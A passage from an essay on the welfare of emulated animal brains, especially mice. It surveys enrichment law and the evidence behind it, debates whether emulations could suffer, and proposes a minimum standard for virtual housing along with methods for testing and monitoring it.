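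A footnote to the same table contains the outcome standard. Breeders must normally give a mouse under 20 g at least 60 cm². For a short time after weaning they may reduce this to 40 cm², which lets them keep 23 mice instead of 15 in a 950 cm² cage. They may do this only if they provide adequate enrichment and the crowding does not cause harm such as more aggression, illness, stereotypies or weight loss.

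Under this rule, somebody who watched the mice for long enough could identify a bad cage even if it was the right size. But the exception lasts only until the breeder sends the mice out, so a stereotypy that began in the crowded cage might not be obvious until they were in the customer's laboratory. A mouse sitting awake and motionless among 22 others would also be easy to miss. With any outcome standard, inspectors can find harm only after the mouse has suffered it.

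Some facilities that kept primates claimed that their enrichment must be adequate because their animals showed no signs of distress. USDA's *Final Report on Environmental Enhancement to Promote the Psychological Well-Being* (1999) calls this reasoning short-sighted, since Congress did not intend facilities to wait for distress before improving a poor cage.

A strict outcome standard could also punish the wrong people. A sanctuary that took in an old pacing bear would fail an inspection that the bear's previous owner might have passed when it was young. The British approach seems better because it requires zoos to make certain provisions, then watch their animals and act on what they see.

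### Which animals came first

Lawmakers started with the animals that people found easiest to sympathise with. In 1985 Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act to provide for dogs and primates, although the best experiments on enrichment were on rats. European farm law is a partial exception, because farmers have had to give caged hens a nest, a perch and litter since 2012. But European laboratories did not have to provide enrichment for rats until 2013, and the American Act still excludes them.

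| Animals | Early evidence | Duty to provide more | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates in American laboratories | Yerkes's recommendation, 1925 | 1991 | 66 years |
| Rats in EU laboratories | Berkeley brain experiments, 1964 | 2013 | 49 years |
| Rats in American laboratories | Berkeley brain experiments, 1964 | None in the Animal Welfare Act | 62 years so far |
| Elephants in British zoos | Welfare survey, 2008 | 2027, with larger enclosures by 2040 | 19 to 32 years |

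The starting dates are debatable, because Yerkes was giving an opinion and the Berkeley group was studying learning, not welfare. Even so, enrichment took roughly two decades or more to become a legal requirement for each of these animals.

England's elephant standards show how long each stage of reform can take. The 2008 survey found that over half of Britain's zoo elephants were lame, three-quarters were overweight and many had stereotypies (Carter, 2023, *Updated zoo standards for care of elephants in England*). In 2013 Defra commissioned a review of its elephant rules and a tool for assessing behaviour, according to a case study in REF, the national assessment of university research. A working group reported in 2021, ministers consulted the public in 2022, and the new standards followed in 2025. Zoos must monitor their elephants' behaviour, including at night, and provide at least two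 hectares outdoors for a group of up to five adults. They have until 2040 to meet the space requirement. That deadline is 32 years after the survey, nearly twice the median lifespan that Clubb and Mason's group found for African elephants born in European zoos.

Lawmakers have not usually asked for much proof that a particular form of enrichment works. In 1991 some commenters complained that USDA had no evidence that its rules would benefit the animals. USDA replied that Congress had ordered it to make rules, that it had over 20 years' experience enforcing the old ones, and that it had twice invited people to send data. In 2025 Berrio wrote that, "despite regulatory pressure", nobody had yet systematically assessed whether structural enrichment improves the welfare of captive macaques. Her own results suggest that it does, so it was reasonable to require it without proof.

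USDA demanded stronger evidence for group housing, which could have caused injuries and would have meant replacing many cages. It weakened that requirement because the evidence conflicted, even though it had cited scientific agreement that isolation harms social animals. Cost and risk seem to have affected the standard of proof at least as much as the strength of the evidence. This is encouraging for virtual environments, where a burrow or a companion costs far less than two hectares of land.

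### Where emulations stand

None of these laws and standards covers an emulation. The EU directive applies to live animals, and the American Act covers warm-blooded animals, alive or dead. The British zoo standards define an animal as a multicellular organism. Treating emulations as Sandberg proposes would therefore take new legislation or a voluntary code. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, but this does not rule out welfare protection for emulations, because animals have welfare laws without being legal persons.

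In Europe, an animal's legal protection would end once its brain was scanned. The directive covers animals bred for the scientific use of their organs or tissues, which should include a mouse bred for brain mapping. The laboratory would have to give that mouse nesting material and some control over its environment, but nobody would have to provide these for its emulation. The directive did not protect the fly behind Eon's model, even when it was alive.

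The directive may even encourage researchers to use emulations. Before officials approve an experiment on animals, they must check whether another method could replace the animals. A good emulation of a mouse would count as a replacement because it is not a live animal. A researcher could move a painful experiment from 20 mice to 10,000 emulated ones and report a reduction in animal use, and no inspector would check the emulated mice's virtual cages.

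## Whether findings from animals carry over to emulated brains

Replacing a few real mice with thousands of emulated ones reduces suffering only if the emulated mice suffer far less, or not at all. The main reason to think that they could suffer is the argument from analogy:

1. Barren housing harms animals through the way their brains process events.
2. An emulation reproduces that processing.
3. A virtual environment supplies the same kind of input as a cage.
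4. So a barren virtual environment would do an emulation the same harm.

"Harm" here can mean impaired behaviour or bad feelings. An emulated vole might turn somersaults for hours and be slow to learn, which anyone could confirm by watching it. To conclude that the vole also feels bad, we need a further premise, that whatever processes events as an animal does also has the animal's experiences. This premise could be false even if the first three are true.

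### How much of the harm passes through the brain

The best evidence for the first premise comes from animals whose surroundings were physically almost the same. In Amat's experiment, paired rats received identical shocks. The rats that could end the shocks did better afterwards, unless the experimenters had inactivated their prefrontal cortex. Young gerbils did much more stereotypic digging when their burrow was transparent than when it was dark. Clear plastic doesn't injure gerbils, so the difference must come from what they perceived.

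Other harms depend more on the rest of the body. Conventional cages make cancer and heart disease worse in rodents, but an emulation has no tumours or arteries unless somebody models them. Some benefits to the brain also start elsewhere in the body. In 2020 Alana Horowitz and colleagues gave inactive old mice blood plasma from old mice that had exercised. The recipients produced more new neurons in the hippocampus and did better in memory tests, apparently partly because of an enzyme from the liver. An emulated mouse might not get this benefit from a running wheel if its liver isn't modelled.

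### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The second premise is true of a perfect emulation by definition, but any real one will be imperfect. Mineault notes that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, nor the cells' electrical properties. He adds that wiring is much the same from fly to fly and largely determines what a fly's circuits do, while in the mammalian cortex more depends on learning. A method that copies a fly fairly well may therefore fail on a mouse, and most of the evidence about housing comes from rodents.

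The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is more worried about neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which can switch a whole circuit on or off. The nematode *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and neuromodulators act on every one of them. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Mandelbaum exaggerates when he says we still have little idea what any of its connections do, since biologists have worked out, for example, the circuit the worm uses to back away from a touch. But his main point is sound. A drug can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections, so a wiring diagram does not record mood. This is a problem for the argument from analogy, because fear and stress probably depend heavily on chemicals the diagram omits.

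The economist Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that almost everyone who takes emulation seriously has long expected to need more than the wiring. He seems to be right, at least about recent work, since neuromodulation is one of the seven scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade models. Mandelbaum's objection therefore counts against treating a wiring-only model as an emulation, but it doesn't show that a more detailed model would fail.

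### Input of the same kind

Mandelbaum thinks that giving an emulation a body and senses would be "a small roadblock at most" compared with copying the brain. That may be true if the aim is just to get a mind working. But good welfare requires more, since a mouse in a barren cage has a working mind and still has poor welfare.

An operator will usually judge a virtual environment by looking at a screen, but mice rely heavily on smell and their whiskers, and they see ultraviolet light. A virtual garden without smells or textures could look lush on the screen while giving an emulated mouse almost nothing to perceive. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Anders Sandberg, raises the possibility that virtual worlds like the online game *Second Life* would be too boring for emulations.

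A virtual environment can also be emptier than any cage. In the 1950s Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed wearing frosted goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many hallucinated. These students could still feel the bed and their own breathing, but an emulation with an unfinished body might feel neither. If the third premise fails in this way, the harm could be worse than the housing experiments would lead us to expect.

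### Whether a copy would feel anything

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he recommends assuming that any emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly. His usual example, given in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. He argues that experimenters should give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, the problems he considers for human emulations include a "blindingly monotonous environment".

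This is a rule for acting under uncertainty. Sandberg does not claim to know that emulations feel, and he would drop the assumption if there were good evidence against it, such as electrical activity in the model that looked nothing like the real animal's.

It is also not always clear which animal is the original. Tuthill's group put a worm's brain in a fly's body, and the principle doesn't specify whether it should have a worm's surroundings or a fly's. Needs come mostly from the brain, which suggests a worm's surroundings, but the brain would get all its information about the world through a fly's body.

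Whether Sandberg's assumption is likely to be true depends on what makes a mental state conscious. Mandelbaum considers three theories. On the higher-order theory, a state is conscious when the animal has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so an accurate copy could be conscious. On the biological theory, consciousness depends on the physical machinery of living brains, perhaps on the way they convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. If so, software would feel nothing, even if it copied the animal's behaviour accurately.

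Ned Block, the best-known defender of the biological theory, bases one argument on a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Sperling briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows of four. They could name only three or four. But when a tone sounded just after the letters vanished, telling them which row to report, they could name three or four from that row, whichever it was. Block infers that they had consciously seen nearly all the letters, although most never became available for them to report. If so, being conscious is not the same as being available to other processes.

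Critics reply that people may have been aware only that the display was full of letters, and held the details unconsciously until the tone sounded. Even if Block is right about the letters, consciousness may not need living cells, because it might depend on some other function that software could copy. Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility, and he suggests that the functions that matter may lie below the level of whole neurons. If so, an emulation could feel, but engineers would have to copy much more of the chemistry.

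Mandelbaum also doubts that anything can have wants without feelings. If he is right, an emulation without feelings would have no motives and would do nothing on its own. Hanson answers that an emulation, by definition, behaves like its original, so it would act as if it had motives whether or not it felt them. A commenter on Hanson's post objects that Hanson has missed the point, because Mandelbaum expects a copy of the wiring alone to behave differently from the original.

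This dispute affects how to interpret a demand test. Suppose an emulated mink pushed heavier and heavier doors to reach a virtual pool. If wanting requires feeling, the mink's persistence would be some evidence that it felt something. If Hanson is right, its persistence would show what it would work for but not whether it felt anything.

Mineault judged in September 2026 that virtual fly brains are not conscious. This is easy to accept for the present models, and Sandberg's test supports it. Shiu's model gives every neuron the same threshold and timing, so its activity can only roughly match a real fly's. This reason for thinking the models are not conscious will weaken as they improve, and the Janelia model is already more lifelike. Sandberg told Ars Technica some years ago that no simulation worried him yet, but that he expected this to change.

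### How small the chance would have to be

Someone who doubts each premise can still have good reason for caution. Suppose there is a 90% chance that barren housing makes a real mouse feel bad, a 50% chance that an emulation copies the relevant processing and input, and a 20% chance that the experience survives copying. The chance that the emulated mouse feels bad is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.09$$

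or 9%. Among 10,000 emulated mice, the expected number that feel bad is 900, compared with 18 among 20 real mice. The three figures are guesses. But the 9% would have to fall below 0.18% before replacing the 20 real mice with 10,000 emulated ones reduced the expected number.

If one emulated mouse can suffer, nearly all of them probably can, which the average does not show. Some philosophers also doubt that two copies with identical experiences count as two sufferers. Still, enrichment takes so few resources that even a few per cent chance that the mice can suffer seems enough to justify it.

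### Pacing without suffering, suffering without pacing

Behaviour may be a poor guide to feeling in an imperfect emulation. A cat whose spinal cord has been cut off from its brain can learn to walk on a treadmill with its hind legs, because circuits in the cord produce the rhythm. An emulation that reproduces the movement circuits well but little else might likewise pace without feeling anything.

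Missing an emulation's distress would be worse than seeing distress that isn't there. An emulation might feel distress but lack the circuits that would turn it into pacing or squealing. Something similar happens very occasionally in surgery, when a patient gets a drag that paralyses the muscles but too little anaesthetic, and lies awake unable to move. Anaesthetists can check for this by tightening a cuff round one forearm before they give the paralysing drug, so that the hand still works and the patient can squeeze when asked. An emulated mouse couldn't follow such a request, but an engineer could check whether its brain activity resembled that of a distressed mouse.

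An early emulation may also have problems that no animal has. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of people. At first her mental processes are so disordered that it is unclear whether she is conscious. Later they resemble dreaming or psychosis, and she thinks coherently only after much more trial and error. According to Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned in 2003 that the first conscious machines would probably have serious mental deficits and would experience them. Better surroundings might do little for such a mind, because the cause of its distress would be inside the model.

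The animal experiments suggest what a model would have to copy before each kind of harm could occur. They have probably not identified everything necessary, and copying what they have identified would not guarantee that the emulation felt the harm.

| Harm | What the model would have to copy |
|---|---|
| Frustrated urge, such as a gerbil's need for a burrow | The circuits that start the urge and those that end it |
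| Stereotypy that has become a habit | The basal ganglia, plus plasticity if the habit forms after the scan |
| Learned helplessness | The dorsal raphe nucleus and its serotonin |
| Boredom | Habituation, and whatever makes monotony unpleasant |
| Chronic stress | Stress hormones and their effects on neurons |
| Reduced brain growth | Rules for growing dendrites, synapses and new neurons |
| Worse cancer or heart disease | Organs outside the brain |

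Leaving a part out does not always protect the emulation. The medial prefrontal cortex is missing from the row on helplessness because it prevents the harm. An emulated rat with a working dorsal raphe but no prefrontal cortex would be like Amat's rats after the drug, and having control over a stressor would not help it. Similarly, an emulated deer mouse with a weak copy of the indirect pathway might jump more than the original did. A half-finished emulation could therefore need better surroundings than the real animal, or suffer even in better surroundings.

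### Changing the mind instead of the surroundings

If barren surroundings do harm only because of how a brain responds to them, an operator could change the brain instead of the surroundings. The philosopher Paul Thompson discussed a similar choice for hens in 2008. Some hens carry a mutation that makes them blind, and blind hens seem to mind crowding less than sighted hens. A farmer with crowded sheds might therefore reduce suffering by switching to blind hens. Most people find the idea repugnant, but Thompson found it hard to give a good argument against it.

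One argument in favour is that if welfare consists of how an animal feels, a blind hen that feels better is better off. The philosopher Bernard Rollin similarly argued that changing an animal's nature is acceptable if the changed animals are no worse off than their parents. He thought removing a caged hen's urge to nest could be an improvement, although giving her a better environment would be preferable. It is also hard to identify a victim, because the blind hen hatches in place of a different, sighted hen and could not have had a sighted life herself.

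One objection to removing a need is that it also removes the pleasure of satisfying it. A gerbil edited so that it never wants a burrow avoids frustration, but it also never feels the relief of reaching one. It may be better off than an ordinary gerbil without a burrow but worse off than one with a burrow. Some critics appeal instead to the animal's dignity or integrity. That objection is weaker, because it is difficult to explain what these are in a hen, or why crowding her would violate them less than blinding her.

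For hens, the comparison with crowded sighted birds is somewhat reasonable, because space costs money. A virtual burrow costs almost nothing, so the operator should compare the edited gerbil with an ordinary gerbil that has a burrow. Editing is usually the worse option in that comparison.

The argument that there is no victim is also weaker for emulations, because editing a running emulation changes an animal that already exists and has its own wants. An operator who edits a saved file before running it might still claim, as the farmer does, to be creating a different animal.

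The editing process could also cause suffering. Bradley and Saad describe Emma's makers repeatedly inducing anxiety or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. An engineer who wanted a gerbil with no need for a burrow would probably have to run many failed versions first. Some might be worse off than the original. Others might stop digging but still want to hide, and the engineer could easily mistake one of these for a success.

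Researchers have a further reason to avoid large edits, since an emulated mouse that lacks a mouse's needs is a poor model of a mouse. Operators who want useful work from emulations and don't care how closely they resemble the original will be more tempted to make such edits. If a housing standard accepted editing as a way to comply, these operators could keep removing needs until an empty room met it.

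Sandberg's virtual painkillers are easier to defend because they are temporary and treat pain that changing the environment may not relieve. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but a virtual body can heal instantly, so even removing pain altogether would be safer for an emulation than for a real animal. Neither painkillers nor removing pain would help with boredom or a frustrated urge to hide.

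### Animals that cannot leave or sign a contract

Even if all the premises of the argument from analogy are true, the harm depends on what operators choose to do. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, borrows a definition on which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something that only the other can provide, and the other is free to refuse. An emulation fits this definition better than almost anything else, because it depends on its operator for its surroundings and its existence.

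He illustrates the moral problem with kittens and puppies that will die before they can feel anything, unless someone accepts a genie's offer to save them and place them in homes. Accepting is clearly fine if the owners will always treat the animals justly, and clearly wrong if the owners enjoy cruelty. Real people are in between, so whether it is right to create an emulated cat or dog depends on how well institutions restrain the people who would control it.

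Chomanski would like human emulations to protect themselves through competition. They could earn money, pay a company to protect them and switch to another if it did badly, or choose to become citizens wherever they got the best treatment. An emulated dog cannot earn money, sign a contract or move to another operator, and it would have trouble even communicating what it wanted.

Chomanski doubts that extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals would work. Lawmakers could exclude emulations, as they have excluded farm animals and laboratory rats and mice. He also cites scholars who say that officials enforce the Act weakly, and one who argues that it harms animals. These are good reasons not to rely on the Act alone, but they don't show that emulated animals would be better off without it.

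Chomanski's alternative is to let other people sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse, though he concedes that they would also profit if abuse continued. He suggests that companies that insure the makers of emulations against liability might help prevent abuse.

Outsiders may also find it hard to sue over the treatment of emulated animals. Marc Jurnove could sue over zoo primates because he had seen them himself, but the public cannot see an emulated mouse on a company's private server. A law would have to give outsiders both the right to sue and some way to inspect the virtual environment. It would also have to define mistreatment so that a court could tell whether an empty room was enough for an emulated mouse.

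## A minimum standard for a virtual environment

A court or an inspector would need a more definite standard than "enrichment", but nobody seems to have published one for housing emulations. Sandberg's 2014 paper raises the question of how to guarantee them a good "quality of life", according to Cision's press release *Can software suffer?*. In the talk that Gizmodo reported, he suggested virtual painkillers for mice but didn't say what their surroundings should contain. Eon Systems is drafting a framework for how faithful an emulation must be, not how it should be housed. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, claims that no legal or ethical framework covers the creation of brains that can suffer.

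Some researchers treat simulated brains as free of ethical limits. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 study that simulated the brain networks behind Parkinson's disease and contains a passing remark that virtual interventions, unlike interventions on patients, have no limitations. This attitude is probably harmless with present models, but it would be a bad habit to carry over to an emulated mouse.

The standard below is therefore new. It is derived from the animal evidence, and no regulator or laboratory has adopted it. It applies to an emulated laboratory mouse with working plasticity, sleep, smell, touch, hunger and fatigue. Ratuski and Weary advise anyone who calls a cage enriched to describe what the enrichment is meant to achieve and how to tell whether it has succeeded, so each provision here has a threshold and a sign that the threshold is too low.

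### What mice work for and what they use

In 1973 Timothy Roper showed that female mice will press a key to get strips of paper, which they build into nests. Nests also keep mice warm, and most laboratories are cooler than mice like. In 2012 Brianna Gaskill and colleagues let mice choose between a warmer cage and a cooler one with up to 10 g of nesting material. The more material the cooler cage had, the more willing the mice were to stay there. A virtual nest that didn't warm the virtual body would lack much of a real nest's value to a mouse.

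Chris Sherwin found in the 1990s that mice will also press a lever repeatedly to reach a running wheel. In 2014 Johanna Meijer and Yuri Robbers reported that wild mice ran in wheels left outdoors, which counts against some researchers' suspicion that wheel-running is itself a stereotypy or an artefact of the laboratory. The evidence on company is more about what mice choose than how hard they will work for it. Male mice, for instance, tend to sleep beside a familiar male when they can.

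Reviewers' advice only partly matches this. Of the 29 reviews that Ratuski and Weary compared, 18 recommended nesting material for mice, 14 recommended company and 12 recommended a shelter. Only one recommended running wheels, and only under certain conditions.

Nobody has ranked all these things by how hard mice will work for them, as Mason's group did for mink, so the standard also relies on how much mice use them. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues gave their enriched mice a permanent nest, shelter and running disc, plus five other items that they replaced every week. They recorded what each mouse did in successive 15-second intervals. The mice actively used the disc in 35% of intervals. Just after the researchers filled the food puzzles, the mice worked at the most popular one in 53% of intervals. A raised second floor was popular for both activity and rest, and the mice built their nests under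 it. They used swings and tubes fixed to the cage top in only 2.5–6% of intervals.

### The standard

| Provision | Threshold | Source of the number | Sign that it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness: nest | 10 g of material that the mouse can carry and shape, and a dark shelter | Animal data | The mouse works for more material or keeps moving its nest |
| Richness: company | At least one familiar companion | Chosen | The mouse works to reach other mice |
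| Richness: running | A wheel or disc, always available | Animal data | The mouse queues for it or works to reach another |
| Richness: other items | Five, including a food puzzle and a raised floor | Animal data | The mouse works to reach a room with more |
| Novelty: renewal | The five items change every seven days of subjective time, while the nest stays | Animal data | By the last day, the mouse uses the items less than half as much as on the first |
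| Novelty: stock | 20 items in rotation | Calculated | The mouse ignores returning items |
| Control: switches | The mouse can change the light and warmth and shut itself away, with a $\Delta P$ of at least 0.8 | Chosen | The mouse avoids bright light but never uses the switch |
| Control: delay | The software adds no more than 5 milliseconds of subjective time to the sense of touch | Calculated | The mouse moves more normally when the delay is shorter |

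The five items and the weekly change come from a single experiment. Hobbiesiefken's enriched mice did better than mice that already had nesting material and a plastic house, so the whole package seems worth providing. But the researchers didn't try three items or a fortnightly change, so the experiment doesn't show that five items or a weekly change is the minimum needed. A stock of 20 items, divided into four sets of five, lets each item rest for three weeks after its week of use, as Kuczaj's toys did. For an emulation running at 50 times normal speed, the software would have to change the items every 3 hours 22 minutes.

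*Ethical and Reproducible Research Through Animal Welfare* (2025), guidance from the Swedish group Forska utan djurförsök, goes further on novelty and recommends continuous variation, partly to sustain "a sense of control". However, a mouse has no control over changes that somebody else makes, and under the standard the nest stays unchanged so that the mouse has a stable home.

The switches apply the agency requirement to things a mouse is likely to care about. Similarly, a Scottish policy brief on farm animals (SEFARI, 2025) defines agency as including only goal-directed behaviour that animals "are motivated to perform".

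Company will probably require more computation than any other provision, because each virtual companion needs another whole brain emulation. A scripted mouse, with a moving body and a few rules but no brain model, would need less. It could be adequate if real mice reacted to it as they do to one another, but nobody has shown that it would be. An operator who already runs thousands of copies can house some of them together instead. Laboratory mice of one inbred strain usually live together well, at least if they are female. Copies that also share every memory might behave differently, so operators should watch the first groups for fights.

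### How to find better thresholds

An operator could replace the chosen numbers by letting the emulation choose between two rooms and charging it for access to the richer one, as in a demand test. The operator then looks for the level beyond which the mouse no longer pays for more. Let $R(k)$ be the most lever presses that a mouse in a room with $k$ items will make to reach a room with two more. Let $R_0$ be the most it will make to reach a room exactly like its own. The threshold is the smallest $k$ for which

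$$R(k) - R_0 \approx 0$$

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Room the mouse has | Room it can pay for | Most presses it makes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 4 items | 60 |
| 4 items | 6 items | 35 |
| 6 items | 8 items | 12 |
| 8 items | 10 items | 5 |
| 8 items | The same 8 items | 5 |

The threshold here is eight items. The last row is needed because a mouse may visit another room just to check it, and without that comparison an operator might mistake patrolling for a wish for more toys. The mouse should also know both rooms well before the test begins, or it may work to enter a room only because the room is new.

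A test with only a few mice could set the threshold too low, because the operator would probably find no significant difference between $R(k)$ and $R_0$ even if the mice badly wanted more. The standard should therefore require the operator to show that any remaining difference is small, for example less than a tenth of the work a mouse will do for food. That takes many mice, and they should come from scans of several animals.

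The task required for access also has to be a burden to the emulation. A real mouse gets tired of pressing a lever. If the virtual body never tires, 1,000 presses may take the emulation very little effort, and it will appear to want everything strongly. Making it wait for access would then be a better test, because waiting takes up time it could spend on something else.

Choice tests in software have a loose precedent. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares verbal and behavioural tests of AI systems' preferences. Dataconomy (2025) reports that some of the systems' stated preferences correlated strongly with their behaviour in a virtual environment. A mouse can't say what it prefers, so an operator could check its choices only against its behaviour and its brain.

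Because animals don't always choose what is good for them, an operator should also check that stereotypy, waking inactivity and the growth of connections in the brain stop improving at about the same level of enrichment.

### Starting rich and reducing

The search for a minimum standard raises an ethical problem, because finding where conditions become too poor requires putting emulations in poor conditions. The order of the tests greatly affects how much time emulations spend in them. Suppose there are 12 levels of richness, level 8 is the lowest acceptable one, and each test puts 20 emulated mice at one level for seven subjective days, or 140 mouse-days.

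| Order of tests | Levels tested | Mouse-days below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the bottom and go up | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 980 |
| Keep halving the range | 6, 9, 7, 8 | 280 |
| Start at the top and go down | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7 | 140 |

Halving the range is the quickest method, and an engineer would probably choose it by habit. Working down from the top of the range takes two more tests, but mice spend half as long in inadequate rooms.

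The operator can reduce the harm further by letting the mouse move freely between the rich room where it lives and a duller one with a treat in it. If a single seed is enough to keep the mouse in the duller room all night, it gives up little by staying, but if it takes the seed and goes straight home, the duller room probably lacks something it wants. The test measures how much the mouse values what is missing without depriving the mouse of it.

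A night's visit can't show how a room would affect mice over several months, though. Some mice would have to live at the proposed minimum for that long, and this should be the last test, run only after that level has passed all the others. The operator should stop it at the first sign of trouble and return the mice to the rich room.

Finding the minimum by removing items may also set it a little too high. Cussen and Mench's parrots got worse when they lost things they were used to, and an emulated mouse might likewise react badly to losing an item it would not have missed if it had never had it. Since virtual objects are so easy to provide, it is better to set the minimum too high than too low.

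### What an operator can record

Researchers usually see only a small part of a real animal's life. Hobbiesiefken's observers scored one hour of each mouse's behaviour after 16 weeks in the cages, equal to about 0.04% of those 16 weeks. Software could log every movement an emulated mouse made.

Complete records of brain activity are harder to keep. If each of a mouse's 70 million neurons fires once a second on average, and each pulse takes eight bytes to store, the log grows by 560 megabytes a second, or about 48 terabytes per subjective day. It would be better to store summaries for every region of the brain as the emulation runs, and full detail only for short random samples and anything unusual. Storing only the starting state and the sensory input would also save space, but the operator would have to rerun the model whenever an inspector wanted to look at something. This would put the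 mouse through the same hours again, including any fight the inspector was investigating.

Such monitoring would raise privacy concerns for people. A list of rights for human-like emulations proposed in 2010 included the right to conceal one's mental states. A mouse gains nothing from that right and has no way to report that something is wrong except through monitoring.

Records of behaviour can mislead if, as with Eon's fly, separate controllers move the body. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique by a group that promotes brain emulation, argues that with such a body even a random number generator could seem to behave like a fly. If an emulated mouse paced, an operator could narrow down the cause in this order:

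1. Send random signals to the same body in the same room. If it still paces, the fault is in the body or the room's software, and no emulation had to take part in the test.
2. Check whether the brain's activity repeats along with the steps. If only the legs repeat, the controller is the likely cause.
3. Move the mouse to an equally rich room built with different software. If the pacing stops, something in the first room was provoking it, such as an invisible wall across the way to the nest.
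4. Find out whether the scanned animal paced. If it did, the emulation may have inherited the habit.

If all four checks find nothing, the operator should assume that the surroundings are inadequate and improve them.

Engineers can suppress a stereotypic behaviour without meaning to, then believe that the surroundings have prevented it. Suppose an emulated mouse's motor neurons signal a jump 400 times a night, but its virtual body cannot jump. The mouse will look calm on video. The software should therefore log commands that the body did not carry out, and an inspector should treat repeated failed commands as if the movements had happened. Adding a little randomness to the mouse's path could also hide pacing from a program that looks for identical routes.

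A very simple environment can also make a mouse look purposeful. The Carboncopies Foundation suspects that the world of Eon's fly is so simple that it allows only one correct action at a time. A mouse led this way from food to water to nest would perform no stereotypies, but it would make no decisions either. The Foundation also wants researchers to check the brain's internal activity when the animal isn't performing a task. This is good advice for welfare too, since boredom is most likely to show then.

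Looking for distress in the brain activity itself would be more direct. Researchers could record real mice in mildly unpleasant and pleasant situations, find patterns that distinguish the two, and look for those patterns in the emulation. The theory for this is still immature. Budaev (2020), in *Computational animal welfare*, proposes studying wellbeing through computer models of how animals predict and evaluate events, but describes the proposal as at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that the field has no standard criteria for judging whether an emulation is accurate. If an emulation lacked the distress pattern, researchers might therefore be unable to tell whether it felt fine or the engineers had left out the chemistry that produces the pattern.

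### Faults that no cage has

A cage can't lag, freeze or lose its smell. In a virtual environment, faults like these could matter more than the number of toys.

A virtual environment without smell and touch may disturb a mouse's sense of where it is. In an experiment published in *Science*, Mayank Mehta's group recorded from rats' place cells, neurons that normally fire in one particular place, as the rats ran along a virtual track. According to *Digital Consciousness*, a mailing-list copy of a news report, some of these cells shut off and others responded to how far the rat had run rather than where it was. Mehta suspects that the cells needed nearby cues, such as smells, sounds and textures. If he is right, five different objects in an odourless room might not give an emulated mouse five distinct places. Mice also recognise one another largely by smell, so without it a familiar companion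 could seem like a stranger every time they met.

A provision should count only if the emulated mouse can perceive it through the senses a real mouse would use. An operator could test this by changing one property of an object at a time, such as its scent, and checking whether the mouse reacts.

Delays matter most for touch. A mouse exploring an object sweeps its whiskers back and forth about ten times a second, so each sweep takes about 100 milliseconds. Eon's 15-millisecond update would report a contact up to 15% of a cycle late, or

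$$\frac{15}{100} \times 360^\circ = 54^\circ$$

By then the whisker has moved, so the object will seem to be in the wrong place. The table's 5-millisecond limit allows an error of 5% of a cycle, which is a chosen tolerance.

A small delay might even be worse than a large one. Alicea predicts in *Animal-oriented Virtual Environments* that animals will respond most emotionally when a virtual world is slightly out of step in space or time, and less when it matches perfectly or not at all. He bases this on the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at an almost human robot, which researchers had seen only in people and other primates. There is no direct evidence for the prediction in mice, but an operator who cuts a delay from 200 milliseconds to 20 still shouldn't assume, without checking, that the mouse is better off.

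Pauses are harmless if the brain and the room stop together, because no subjective time passes for the mouse. If the room freezes while the brain keeps running, the mouse can't move, feel or hear anything. At 50 times normal speed, a two-second server fault would leave it like that for 100 seconds. The rule should be that the brain stops whenever its input does. The same rule would cover a mouse that falls through a badly built floor. It would sense something no real mouse experiences, and the software could pause it until somebody fixed the floor.

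Companions have to stop and restart together too. If two mice fight and the operator restores only the loser from a save made before the fight, only the winner will remember it.

### Adapting the standard for a fly

Most of the table would be pointless for Eon's present fly, which neither learns nor gets hungry. The standard would only require that each urge can end. If a bug left the virtual dust on the fly's antennae, for example, the fly would keep grooming without effect, much as a gerbil digs at a plastic floor. The present fly very probably feels nothing, but the check takes only a line of code.

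A fly with working plasticity would need more, though there is little evidence about how much. It might need company, since in 2021 Wanhe Li and colleagues reported that fruit flies kept alone for a week slept less and ate more than flies in groups. Its world would also have to update faster than a mouse's, because many flies can see a light flicker more than 100 times a second. Eon's world updates 67 times a second, so it might look to a fly like a series of jumps. An operator would have to replace the numbers for nests, wheels and weekly changes with ones found by offering flies choices.

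### Adapting it for an elephant

An elephant is much harder to provide for. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) notes that ethical constraints grow as the field moves from flies to mice and people. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, some 3,700 times as many as a mouse, and a family of ten would need ten such brains. If engineers had scanned only one elephant, the other nine would have to be copies of her with the same memories, and none would be her mother or her calf. Nobody knows whether she would accept them as company. A scripted family would need far less computing power, but it would have to fool an animal that recognises many other elephants by voice.

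Distinct sites, like those that would suit an emulated polar bear, would replace the five items. Six would be a reasonable starting number, but it is a judgement, as most of the other numbers would be. She would also need problems that get harder as she learns. A three-week rest might not make an old object interesting again to an animal that remembers places for years.

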